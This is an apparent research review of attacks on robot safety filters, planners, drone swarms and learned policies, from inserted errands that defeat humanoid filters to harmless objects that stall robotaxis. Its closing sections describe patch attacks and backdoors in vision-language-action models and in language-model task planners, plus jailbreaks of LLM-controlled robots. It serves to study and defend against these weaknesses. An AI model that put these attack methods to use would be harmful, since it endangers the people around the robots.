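In this example, a hypothetical arm is 0.20 m from an obstacle when the filter starts to act. The index is $\phi = 0.05 - d + 0.5v$, so $k$ is 0.5 seconds. The motors can brake at up to 3.5 m/s². The filter enforces exactly its required rate, so the initial deceleration is $(v_0 + r)/0.5$.

Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s. The motors can deliver the initial braking only if $(1.0 + r)/0.5 \le 3.5$, which means that $r$ can be at most 0.75. To avoid contact, the stopping distance must be no more than 0.20 m:

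$$0.5\left[1.0 - r\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1.0}{r}\right)\right] \le 0.20.$$

A rate of 0.63 just fails this test and 0.64 passes, so the filter works only for $r$ between about 0.64 and 0.75. At 1.1 m/s, the motors allow a rate of at most 0.65, but stopping in time requires a rate of about 0.83.

| Speed (m/s) | Required rate $r$ (m/s) | Initial braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
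| 1.0 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.280 | Hits the obstacle |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 0.199 | Stops 1 mm short |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 3.50 | 0.182 | Stops 18 mm short |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 3.60 | – | Beyond the motors |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 3.50 | 0.228 | Hits the obstacle |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 3.86 | – | Beyond the motors |

No value of $r$ works at 1.1 m/s, although the arm could have stopped in time. Full braking from that speed takes $1.1^2/(2 \times 3.5)$, or about 0.17 m. The filter fails because its rule lets the braking weaken as the arm slows. With $r$ at 0.65, deceleration starts at 3.5 m/s² and drops to 1.3 m/s² by the end. Some fixed value of $r$ works at speeds up to about 1.04 m/s, while full braking works up to about 1.18 m/s, so between those speeds the filter fails at every value of $r$ even though the arm can stop.

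A manufacturer could fix this with an update that changed the rule, but not with one that changed only $r$. Changing the rule is easy for one arm and one obstacle. If a filter required a rate of 1.0 and braked as hard as possible whenever it could not meet that requirement, it would brake at full strength until the arm slowed to 0.75 m/s, then follow its rule, and stop the arm after about 0.19 m. Projected SSA works this way, but Bao and colleagues found a scenario that defeated it on a humanoid, where many constraints can compete.

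The example also depends on the filter starting late. At 1.0 m/s this index reaches zero when the arm is still 0.55 m away, and a filter that started braking there could hold the index at zero and keep the arm from ever getting within 5 cm. The arm therefore has to reach 0.20 m at full speed before the filter acts on that obstacle. This would happen if the robot detected the obstacle late. The index can also jump if the filter tracks the nearest part of the body and a faster-moving part becomes the nearest. Bao and colleagues say that an inserted errand can put the robot in a bad state before the critical constraint becomes active, but in their appendix they start from that state without deriving how the robot reaches it. This leaves a gap in the argument about low rates but not in the one about high rates, because there the filter can lack a solution as soon as the index rises above zero.

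### How permitted errands lead to a dead end

An attacker who can only submit requests can't directly set the speed or posture of a robot's arm. But every errand leaves the robot in some state, and its next task starts from there. Bao and colleagues imagine a hospital robot taking medication to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water too, and the scheduler fits the errand in.

Let $S(x, G)$ be 1 if the robot reaches goal $G$ successfully from state $x$, and 0 if it fails, and let $T(x, G)$ be the state it ends up in. The original goal is $G_1$ and the attacker's errand is $G'$. The attack works if

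$$S(x_0, G_1) = 1, \qquad S(x_0, G') = 1, \qquad S\big(T(x_0, G'),\, G_1\big) = 0.$$

A scheduler that checks each request against the robot's present state will accept both. The errand may also end in a place that looks harmless but leave the robot in a dangerous posture. With the wrist in the same position, the elbow can be in many different positions, and each gives the robot a different ability to pull away from whatever it meets next.

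The filter doesn't prevent this because at each cycle it finds the smallest correction that satisfies the rule now, without estimating whether a safe command will exist in later cycles. A correction that takes the wrist round one obstacle may fold the elbow against another. A series of such corrections, each the smallest available, can lead the robot to a position from which no command satisfies every constraint.

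### What the tests found

Bao and colleagues ran their tests on *SPARK* (2025), a testbed that includes simulated humanoid tasks and safety filters. In simulations with a single obstacle, they found at least one successful attack on each of the seven filters. However, the researchers chose both where to put the obstacle and what errand to request, while the attacker in their threat model can choose only the errand.

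The paper's table for this experiment gives the closest approach to the obstacle during the original tasks as between 0.0187 and 0.2729 cm. If that is right, the arm missed the obstacle by less than 3 mm even when nobody interfered, so these tasks were already close to failing. The unit may be a mistake for metres. In that case, the gaps were between about 2 and 27 cm, and the result is more impressive.

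One attack on SSA shows both failures. The errand left the arm moving too fast for the filter's required rate, so the arm hit the obstacle even though the filter was already turning it away. Raising the rate stopped the attack, but raising it further made the attack work again. In that case, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow during the movement, and the control authority there was too small to achieve the required rate. The braking example also has a narrow band of workable settings.

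They then took one scenario per filter, chosen at random from those with upper-body movement and a fixed obstacle, and set it up on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The real robot failed in the same way as the simulated one for all seven filters. This is good evidence that the failures aren't a quirk of the simulator. The test can't give a failure rate, and it didn't cover moving obstacles or walking. The team stopped there because they expected that a collision or sudden stop could ruin a robot worth about $50,000.

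A third experiment compared a guided search for harmful errands with a random one. The guided search found 3,277 failures and the random search found 1,760, counting collisions and stuck robots together. The random search is arguably more worrying, because about 35% of the errands it tried led to a failure. In rooms like these, an ordinary user could easily cause a failure by accident, and an attacker might not need to know much. But the researchers chose these scenarios because they already knew an attack existed in each, so the 35% figure can't be applied to rooms in general.

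Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract says that the guided search found three times as many attacks as the baseline, but the introduction says 1.86 times, which matches the counts of 3,277 and 1,760. The text describes 35 scenarios, five for each filter, but the results table counts 40. The table's percentages also fit 40, because 40 scenarios with 125 trials each make 5,000 trials, and 3,277 is 65.5% of 5,000. The abstract refers to filters "shipped with humanoid robots", but the ethics statement says that manufacturers have not yet put the tested filters into products. These inconsistencies don't affect the derivation, but 1.86 is the ratio to quote, and the paper is not evidence about robots now on sale.

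Nobody appears to have published a reply yet. The nearest thing to an independent check is an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026), which tests filters from the same collection without any inserted errands. Ghosh and colleagues put 5, 15 or 30 obstacles around a simulated G1 and counted the time steps in which it was in collision. The counts were 0, 35 and 106 with the CBF filter, and 0, 164 and 136 with SSS. SSA had 166 such steps even with five obstacles. Some runs also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, which would be expected from a filter without enough control authority, though the preprint doesn't measure how often this happened. The tests used one benchmark task, so the ranking of the filters may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that crowding alone can defeat these filters, and that an attacker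 would be exploiting a weakness that accidents can also expose.

### What the analysis leaves open

In the threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the filter, the room and the robot's next task. Bao and colleagues suggest that someone who knew less might infer the rest by probing the robot, but leave that for future work. They also say they don't know how common the vulnerability is. Many combinations of task and room allow no successful attack, and the paper gives no method for telling which ones do, so a hospital could not use it to work out whether its own wards are at risk.

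Their analysis also leaves out perception. A real humanoid has to estimate where it is and where the obstacles are, and errors in those estimates could spoil an attack that depends on a precise posture, but they could also make the filter worse. When Ghosh and colleagues added noise to the distances that the filters received, a method that steers by simulated repulsion from obstacles had far more collision steps, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. Delayed obstacle data also affected safety and task performance. It is therefore not yet known whether a complete robot would be easier or harder to attack than the idealised one.

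There is also some evidence that safety filters can work, from a task where the designers knew the workspace well. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a human operator guided a robot to the correct switch and then deliberately steered it towards one that it must not touch. The robot made no accidental contact in any of the 12 attempts, and in 11 of them its approach to the wrong switch triggered an automatic return. This is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true contact rate could still be up to about 22% (at 95% confidence). In at least one attempt, the filter was not changing the operator's command when the robot was closest to the wrong switch, so it may not explain every success. The study also gave its filter an outdated map of a panel that had since moved, and a filter with such a map guards the panel's old position.

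### Remedies and feasibility guarantees

The simplest remedy Bao and colleagues propose is to ban inserting errands into scheduled work. An attacker would then have to guess which task will follow the errand, but a nurse who wanted a glass of water brought with the medication would have to wait for a separate trip. Some risk remains, because an errand at the end of the queue still determines the posture in which the robot starts the next person's task.

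Another proposal is for the filter to adapt its settings as the task and surroundings change. No existing method finds the right settings for arbitrary tasks and environments, and *SPARK* leaves automatic tuning to future work. The filter would have to adapt early, too. In the braking example, once the arm is 0.20 m away at 1.1 m/s, no suitable value of $r$ remains. *SPARK* also considers a monitor that halts the robot on collision, but warns that an emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall.

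Another option, which the paper does not list, is to simulate the whole new schedule before accepting an errand. The paper's searches averaged 61 minutes for 125 trials on an Apple M3 computer, or about half a minute per trial, so checking a single request might be practical. The simulation would need an accurate model of the room and would not account for anything that moved afterwards.

Bao and colleagues think that only predictive control with guarantees of feasibility could remove the vulnerability, and they describe this as an open research problem. The aim is recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe command exists now, one will also exist at the next cycle. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that, to this end, a predictive safety filter accepts a command only if the robot could still follow a backup path to a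 safe resting state afterwards. For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, that state can simply be standing still somewhere clear, but a walking humanoid may fall over if it freezes mid-step.

The strongest guarantees so far cover simpler machines. Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026), in *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, derive exact conditions under which a filter for a class of linear systems always has a solution, and show that some settings fail them. If their procedure finds no workable settings, it loosens the limit on the control input, which helps only if the motors can exceed the original limit. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives a way to certify that a filter will keep having a solution, again for linear systems. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control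 Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, deal with a robot that starts outside its safe region, as the braking arm does, and demonstrate their method on obstacle avoidance in two dimensions. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) proves that a robot with weaker motors needs more time to recover, a trade-off much like the one in the humanoid filters.

For more complex robots, engineers could in principle calculate every state from which the robot can remain safe. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, explain that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, which makes it infeasible for a whole legged body. Their filter instead simulates a four-legged robot's next five footsteps and searches for safer ones if it predicts a collision. It needs an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, replans only three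 times a second while the leg controller runs at 50 cycles a second, and assumes that the position and shape of every obstacle are known in advance. In simulation, the robot had far fewer collisions with this filter than with the alternatives, but it still touched obstacles for about 30 time steps per run.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one neural network to estimate whether a safe future exists and a second to correct the robot's commands accordingly. They first tried it on a problem much like the braking arm, a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. It stayed safe from every start where that was possible. In the other 350 of 4,096 starts, it braked at once and kept the violation as small as any other method did. On a simulated G1 that had to walk without entering a space reserved for a person, it raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95%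 and kept 97% of the unfiltered task score. When the researchers also pushed the robot, 85.45% of runs were safe, compared with 21.53% without a filter. In the worst cases the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person, which a one-step filter cannot plan.

Zhang and colleagues say that their method has no formal guarantee, because the networks only approximate the true answer. Their tests used pushes and walking commands, so they don't show how the filter would perform on errands chosen to make it fail. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) does prove recursive feasibility, for groups of robots that each keep a backup manoeuvre available. But the proof assumes that whenever two robots come close enough to interact, both can still carry out their backup manoeuvres. The braking arm violates a similar assumption, because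 the arm is already too close and moving too fast when its filter starts to act.

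## Simulation and laboratory tests of planned behaviour

Bao and colleagues found harmful errands by having a computer try thousands of them on a simulated robot. Other researchers had already tested planners in much the same way. Software testers call the technique fuzzing. A program generates many inputs, runs the system on each, and then varies the ones that came closest to causing a failure. Ordinary fuzzing looks for software crashes, but a planner can halt a car on an empty road while its software keeps running normally. Testers therefore have to define a bad decision before they can search for one, and that definition largely determines what the search can find.

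### Cars that stop for harmless objects

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for vulnerabilities in the part of a driving system that decides when to stop, change lane or cross a junction. They tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source driving systems. They assumed an attacker who can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car, and these have to obey the traffic rules. The attacker can't tamper with the car, its software or its sensors.

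The team excluded anything that really blocks the road, since a car ought to stop for that. In simplified form, they looked for violations of

$$\text{every added object is harmless} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car keeps going}.$$

An object is harmless if driving norms let a car ignore it. Examples are a box that lies wholly off the road and a pedestrian who shows no sign of leaving the pavement. The tool PlanFuzz generates only scenes in which the objects are harmless, so every stop it finds is one that a competent human driver wouldn't make.

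The team recorded 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation and used the individual planning decisions as starting points. The paper gives the number of these decisions as 28,789 in its evaluation but 11,912 in its introduction. PlanFuzz found nine weaknesses, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can make the car stop permanently. Another prevents it from changing lanes, so it may never reach its destination, and the last causes an emergency stop.

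One of the nine is probably a coding mistake, and the others come from cautious rules that the software applies as written. At a junction with stop signs, for example, Apollo lets whoever arrived first go first. But it counts bicycles parked near the junction as traffic that got there earlier, and because they never leave, the car never moves. Both systems also keep a fixed sideways gap between the car and any stationary object, so they can treat an empty lane on a narrow road as blocked. The gap is 0.4 metres in Apollo 5.0 and 1.2 metres in Autoware, which suggests that engineers do not agree on how much caution is enough.

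For three of the weaknesses, Wan and colleagues ran the complete driving software in a simulator more than ten times. In the Autoware case, the car stopped on a clear road and had not moved half an hour later. They then tested the Autoware weakness using sensor data recorded from a real Lincoln MKZ in a car park. A person drove the car for safety, and the team ran Autoware's detection and planning software on the recorded data. The planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This showed that real sensor readings lead to the wrong decision, but the test did not involve a real car stopping itself.

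### Robot arms and wheeled robots

A motion planner searches for a movement that brings a robot, or its hand, to a target without hitting anything. In *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*, Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), of King's College London, tested two attacks that make small changes to the robot's physical surroundings. A "planner failure" attack leaves the planner unable to find any movement. A "blindspot" attack uses places that the robot's sensors can't see, so that the planner returns a movement that seems clear but ends in a collision.

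The planner failed 95% of the time under the first attack and collided 90% of the time under the second. These figures come from problems generated with an existing benchmark tool, in surroundings an attacker had already arranged, so they don't measure how often a planner fails in an ordinary workshop.

The blindspot attack is hard to prevent through design because the planner has to make some assumption about space the robot's sensors can't observe. If it treats that space as empty, the robot may hit a hidden object. If it treats the space as solid, the robot avoids that collision, but anyone can block its path by obstructing the sensors' view.

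*Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes obstacles that an attacker can use to defeat planning for a robot arm without first querying the planner, which makes the attack easier. It reports tests in simulation and in the real world.

By Wan and colleagues' standard, Colledanchise's cardboard boxes would not count as an attack, because they are in the way and the robot is right to go round them. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tests an attack much closer to the robbery, in which the attacker adds obstacles to a robot's route to delay it. The robot plans its route with A*, a standard method of finding the shortest path across a grid. The attack caused an average delay of 36% in simulation and also worked on a real robot. Delays were longest in confined places such as tunnels, where the robot had few other routes.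 However, the researchers inserted the obstacles with malicious software, so the tests don't show that a person could do the same by hand. They also measured delay, whereas the thieves have to steer the robot to a particular alley.

### Drone swarms

Drones in a swarm respond to one another as well as to their surroundings, so an outsider who influences one of them may influence the rest. In *SwarmFlawFinder*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022) searched for ways to do this. Their attacker knows the mission and the swarm's coordination algorithm but has no access to the swarm's drones, and can only fly other drones nearby without hitting them. The team counted a mission as failed if a drone in the swarm crashed or the mission took more than about twice its usual time.

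The researchers started with 46 algorithms that had public code. Twenty wouldn't run, and another 22 either involved no real cooperation between drones or had no way to add outside objects. They tested the remaining four for 24 hours each, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones, and found 42 flaws. The algorithms' developers confirmed all of them.

One of these flaws shows how safe rules can combine badly. In a program called Adaptive Swarm, four drones carry an object on strings, and each drone works out its direction by adding up several forces:

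$$F = F_{\text{goal}} + F_{\text{obstacle}} + F_{\text{attacker}}.$$

The first pulls the drone towards its destination, and the other two push it away from whatever is close. Each is sensible on its own, but their sum can point straight at an obstacle. When it does, the result is a crash with a moving obstacle that the swarm could normally avoid, even though the attacking drone has touched nothing. Jung and colleagues reproduced this crash with real drones in their laboratory. They don't describe hardware tests of the other flaws in similar detail, so most of the evidence is from simulation.

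Some of the 42 were plain bugs. One search algorithm kept assigning tasks to drones that had crashed, then waited forever for them to finish. Others were behavioural vulnerabilities that were easy to patch, often by changing ten lines of code or fewer. This counts against any general claim that manufacturers can't fix such weaknesses with an update. Applying all the fixes to an algorithm added an average overhead of between 2.2% and 11.4%.

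*RSFuzz* (2024), which presents a different testing tool, criticises this method for low precision and heavy computation. Later studies also consider a wider range of attackers. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), a swarm spreads out to watch an area, and each robot covers the ground nearer to it than to any other robot. Hostile members exploit the robots' tendency to move away from each other. A hostile robot can occupy a patch of ground without watching it, and the others will still leave that patch to it.

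Other work combines behavioural weaknesses with false signals. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) showed that an attacker who feeds one drone a false GPS position can push other drones off course. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) tests this on two control algorithms, with swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and false positions that are off by 5 or 10 metres. Its success rates range from 28% to 100%. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) injects false data into two collision-avoidance algorithms, tests them in two simulators and on small Crazyflie drones, and reports five design flaws. A single false reading could shift robots out of position or make them collide. Unlike the box thieves, these attackers need to corrupt a signal, but the drones that veer away from a misplaced neighbour are still following their own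 rules correctly.

### Why loosening a rule is risky

The attacks that exploit caution work because a rule such as "stop if unsure" or "keep your distance" picks the robot's action from its surroundings, and other people control part of those surroundings. Suppose the rule chooses action $\pi(s,h)$, where $h$ is the part of the scene that a stranger can change and $s$ is everything else. If $H$ is the set of changes open to the stranger, then the stranger can choose any action in

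$$\{\pi(s,h) : h \in H\}.$$

Each action in this set may be a safe response to the scene that prompts it. But if one of them is a permanent stop, a stranger can make the robot stop permanently.

Making the robot less cautious would reduce needless stops but increase missed hazards, the same tradeoff as with the delivery robot that waited beside a bag. An example with invented numbers shows how large this tradeoff can be. Suppose a robot measures the gap between its path and an object, and stops if the measurement is smaller than a buffer $b$. The measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. One object is harmless, 30 cm clear of the path, and another is just close enough for the robot to touch. If $b$ is in centimetres and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a needless stop is $\Phi((b-30)/10)$ and the chance of a missed hazard is $1-\Phi(b/10)$.

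| Buffer | Stops for the harmless object | Fails to stop for the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 84% | 0.003% |
| 30 cm | 50% | 0.13% |
| 20 cm | 16% | 2.3% |
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 16% |

Halving the buffer from 40 cm to 20 cm makes the needless stop about five times less likely but the missed hazard about 700 times more likely. The stranger can also adapt by moving the harmless object to 20 cm from the path, where it is still harmless but the robot with the smaller buffer stops for it half the time.

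More accurate measurement reduces both needless stops and missed hazards. With an error of 5 cm instead of 10 cm, a 20 cm buffer causes a needless stop 2.3% of the time and a missed hazard 0.003% of the time. Wan and colleagues also suggest shrinking the buffer when the car slows down, because a slow car needs less room. An attacker could then delay the car but might not be able to stop it permanently. The researchers don't offer a finished design, since the right margin also depends on vehicle size and road conditions. They warn against simply cutting the existing buffers, which developers may have tuned to prevent collisions.

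The repairs to Adaptive Swarm show the same conflict. Jung and colleagues applied six fixes, separately and together, and reran their search for 24 hours each time. The table gives the number of failed test missions for four versions.

| Version of the program | Crashes | Stalled missions | Slow missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 708 | 671 | 175 |
| Drones react more strongly to obstacles | 126 | 453 | 0 |
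| Leader waits for drones that fall behind | 711 | 553 | 240 |
| All six fixes | 0 | 101 | 3 |

When the drones reacted more strongly to obstacles, crashes fell by 82%. But one kind of stall, in which some drones fall so far behind that the swarm can't progress, rose from 242 cases to 453. With all six fixes in place, the crashes disappeared but some stalls remained, because drones that both waited for each other and reacted strongly to obstacles easily got stuck. The team then halved the increase in sensitivity to obstacles and found no more flaws in another 24 hours of testing. They had to find this compromise by hand, and a different mission might need a different one.

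More caution can also cause crashes. In SocraticSwarm, another of the four programs, the drones avoided outside objects so strongly that they flew into each other. Making the drones less sensitive fixed the problem.

### Inferring a robot's rule by watching it

To exploit a rule, an attacker needs some idea of what it is. Anyone can read the code of Apollo and Autoware, but a company can keep its own planner secret. Royset's project at the University of Southern California examines how much an observer could still infer about such a planner. According to USC Viterbi, the project will run for five years with $2.1 million in funding and includes UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the Naval Postgraduate School. The 2024 announcement describes plans but no results, though other research shows how the inference can work.

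One of Royset's examples is a security robot that always patrols a shopping mall counterclockwise. Suppose an observer is comparing two explanations, that the robot always goes counterclockwise and that it picks a direction at random each time. After $n$ counterclockwise rounds, the evidence favours the fixed rule by

$$\frac{1}{(1/2)^n} = 2^n \text{ to } 1,$$

which is 1,024 to 1 after only ten rounds. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the more general form of this reasoning, sequential hypothesis testing, to study opponents who try to read and deceive each other.

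If the observer already knows what kind of rule the robots follow, the task is to estimate its settings. In *Networking the Boids is More Robust Against Adversarial Learning* (2018), the observer knows that members of a simulated flock try to stay together, match direction and avoid crowding. The observer doesn't know how much weight each rule has, what distance the members consider safe, or how far they can see. A learning program estimates these settings by making the model's movements match the observed ones as closely as possible. In simplified form, it looks for

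$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t \big\| x_{t+1} - f_\theta(x_t) \big\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the flock's observed state at time $t$ and $f_\theta(x_t)$ is the next state that the model predicts with settings $\theta$. The observer can then use the fitted model to predict where the flock will go. The title gives the study's main finding, that flocks are harder to learn when their members coordinate over a network than when they rely on sight.

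The box thieves would care more about the robot's destination. *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) considers an observer who only watches a moving agent and tries to infer where it is going, how close it has to get and when it intends to arrive. The agent can move in ways that hide this. *Strategic Inference of Adversarial Navigation Objectives for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) studies the same kind of problem under water. Hiding its destination has drawbacks for a delivery robot, though, because a route that misleads thieves is usually longer, and a robot that moves unpredictably is harder for pedestrians to avoid.

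An attacker may not need a very accurate estimate of a swarm's settings. In *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021), Walton, Kaminer and colleagues computed how to protect a target from a simulated swarm of 100 agents whose cooperation rule the defenders only partly knew. Their results suggest that defenders can do well without refined knowledge of the swarm's settings. If so, people who want to disrupt a useful swarm might manage with rough estimates too.

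Watching a robot reveals only what it does in the situations that arise. Royset's patrol robot reverses direction on Tuesdays at 2 pm, so someone who had watched ten rounds on a Monday would be very confident in a wrong prediction. Many of the cautious rules in Apollo are also hard to observe in normal traffic, because they change the car's behaviour only in unusual scenes. An attacker could interact with the robot instead of just watching it. In *White box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023), one robot attacks another through its obstacle avoidance, first with full knowledge of the victim's behaviour and then without it.

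### What a simulator search can prove

When a search finds a scene that makes a planner fail, it proves that the failure exists, provided that the simulator is accurate enough and the attacker has the assumed knowledge and abilities. The eight weaknesses in Apollo and Autoware that come from cautious rules therefore support the claim that people can exploit a robot when nothing in it is broken, and the hardware tests strengthen that support.

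A search doesn't show how often a failure would happen by chance, because the program picks scenes that are harmful, whether or not they are common. The limited evidence is mixed. Wan and colleagues replaced PlanFuzz's guided search with random sampling of harmless objects and still found all nine weaknesses, in 208 seconds on average instead of 46. That suggests the failures aren't very rare, but the team started both searches from moments at which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. By contrast, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, attacked two driving planners with errors in perception and found that the failures were isolated among the possible inputs, so a slightly different error would often do no harm. Isolated failures are unlikely to happen by accident and are also difficult for an attacker to cause on a real street.

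The number of flaws a search finds does not measure how dangerous a robot is. Jung and colleagues counted 20 flaws in Adaptive Swarm, but these had only six underlying causes. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports 105 flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used drone autopilots, after AI agents proposed 428 candidates and people checked the ones that survived testing. Many of the 105 are ordinary software faults, such as mishandled commands or departures from a communication protocol. In eight cases, the software failed to properly apply a safeguard, such as a limit on where the drone may fly. The total is large mainly because the search covered a broad range of flaws.

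A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a planner is safe. Wan and colleagues point out that their search can stop too early or miss a weakness that appears only on a type of road they didn't include. The same caution applies to the final version of Adaptive Swarm, which survived 24 hours of only one kind of attack on one mission.

Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might use these attacks to damage a robotaxi service, or that someone might use them to block traffic for political reasons, but they cite no case of either. A person can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so most people who are annoyed by one probably wouldn't go to the trouble of leaving rubbish by the roadside. Rubbish might appeal to a rival company, though, because it would be harder to trace to anyone.

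## Experiments on learned behaviour

Wan and colleagues found that two driving systems could treat an empty lane as blocked, and they identified the rule responsible, which required a fixed sideways gap between the car and any stationary object. Engineers can usually make this kind of diagnosis when a planner is built from explicit rules. They can't do so with a learned policy, because they choose the training examples and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure then sets millions or billions of parameters.

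### Weaknesses that nobody wrote

Suppose a team trains a steering policy on $n$ recorded situations, each with the right action attached. To keep the algebra short, let each situation be a single number $o_i$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If a policy $\pi$ gets every recorded situation right, then so does

$$\pi'(o) = \pi(o) + c\,(o-o_1)(o-o_2)\cdots(o-o_n),$$

whatever the value of $c$, because the added term is zero at each recorded situation. Everywhere else the two policies can differ by any amount, yet their training scores are the same. Real training methods tend to produce fairly smooth functions, so a learned policy often does something sensible in a scene it has never met. But nobody specified what it should do there.

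Camera images make the problem worse because an attacker can change many numbers at once. Suppose the policy's output responds to small changes in the image in proportion to weights $w_i$, and the attacker can change each of $N$ numbers by at most $\epsilon$. The largest possible change in the output, and the typical change from random noise of the same size, are

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{N}|w_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^2}.$$

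A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. In a linear policy whose weights are all about the same size, a deliberate change to those numbers moves the output about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size does. Real policies aren't linear, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it explains how a policy can pass every test with noisy sensors and still fail when someone alters the image deliberately.

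An engineer who traced such a failure would find correct arithmetic and no faulty line of code. The parameters that cause the failure also produce the robot's good behaviour, so the engineer can't simply delete them.

### Control policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) gave the classic demonstration in *Adversarial Policies*. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete in pairs, for instance with one trying to run past the other. They froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could only move its own body, and couldn't tamper with the victim's software or sensor readings.

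The new opponents won reliably with less than 3% as much training as the victims had received. In the running game, the winning opponent lay on the ground in a contorted pose the whole time, and the victim fell over. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim did worse against ordinary opponents but much better against this one, so it had been losing because of what it observed. The attack worked better on humanoids than on simpler ant-like robots, which take in fewer numbers about their opponents, as the argument about image size would predict.

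An opponent's posture is true information, so this counts as a behavioural vulnerability even by the narrow definition that excludes false information. However, the attackers had two advantages that a thief who meets a delivery robot in the street lacks. The simulator gave the victims their opponents' exact positions, and the attackers could practise for millions of time steps against a victim that no longer learned.

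Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, applied this kind of search to a real four-legged robot. Learned walking controllers were by then well regarded because they coped with rough ground and hard shoves. The team trained a second network to produce sequences of small disturbances to the controller's sensor readings, its steering commands and the robot's body. Even state-of-the-art controllers failed badly under some of these sequences, both in simulation and on the robot. Random testing would probably miss them, because the effect depends on the order and timing of disturbances that are harmless individually. The sequences of steering commands most resemble the attack by Bao and colleagues, because a user may be entitled to give each command even though the series makes the robot fall.

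### Vision-language-action models

More recent work concentrates on vision-language-action models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to 15 August 2026 and records 58 attacks, 25 of them on these models, and 61 defences.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, ICCV 2025) is one of the best-known studies. The team placed a small, colourful patch in the robot's field of view. They designed two versions of the attack to destabilise the robot's movements and a third to steer them. In the worst case, the patches cut the success rate in simulated tasks by 100%. The team also showed the patch working in a physical setting.

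According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, attacks have since moved from single wrong outputs towards errors that build up over time. Many of these models output a "chunk" of several movements at once. *SilentDrift* (2026) plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present. The backdoor adds slight errors to these chunks so that the robot gradually drifts off course. *TRAP* (2026) uses a physical patch to change the reasoning that some models write out before they act. *State Backdoor* (2026) hides its cue in the robot's state, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the picture or the instruction. *Phantom Menace* (2026) interferes with the robot's sensors.

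Few of these studies involve a complete physical robot. The review lists where the researchers tested each attack, and the first 40 entries in its list break down like this:

| Attacks among the first 40 entries | Real robot named | Simulation only | Partial or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| On vision-language-action models | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| On those models, dated 2026 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

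*State Backdoor* and *Phantom Menace* are the only two papers from 2026 that name a real robot. A paper is listed as tested on a robot whether it reports one demonstration or a hundred trials. "Partial or unclear" includes studies that photographed real scenes or printed real objects but may not have had a robot act on them.

A second review from 2026, also called *SoK* but separate from the humanoid review, covers 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large general-purpose models. It rates each attack by how well the attack worked in its original paper's test setting, so a high rating doesn't mean the attack works on a physical robot. Researchers have also got robots controlled by language models, including wheeled and four-legged ones, to carry out harmful requests that the underlying models are supposed to refuse.

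### Backdoored task planners

Some robots use a language model as their planner. The user asks for coffee, the model writes a list of steps, and other programs carry them out. A robot maker can adapt a large general model to kitchens or warehouses by training a small add-on, leaving the model itself unchanged. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) shows that whoever trains the add-on, or supplies its training data, can plant a backdoor in it. In the experiments, a word in the user's request triggers the backdoor. The attacker can't alter the robot or the large model, and someone has to get the trigger word into a request once the robot is in use.

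In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says this is realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party has trained.

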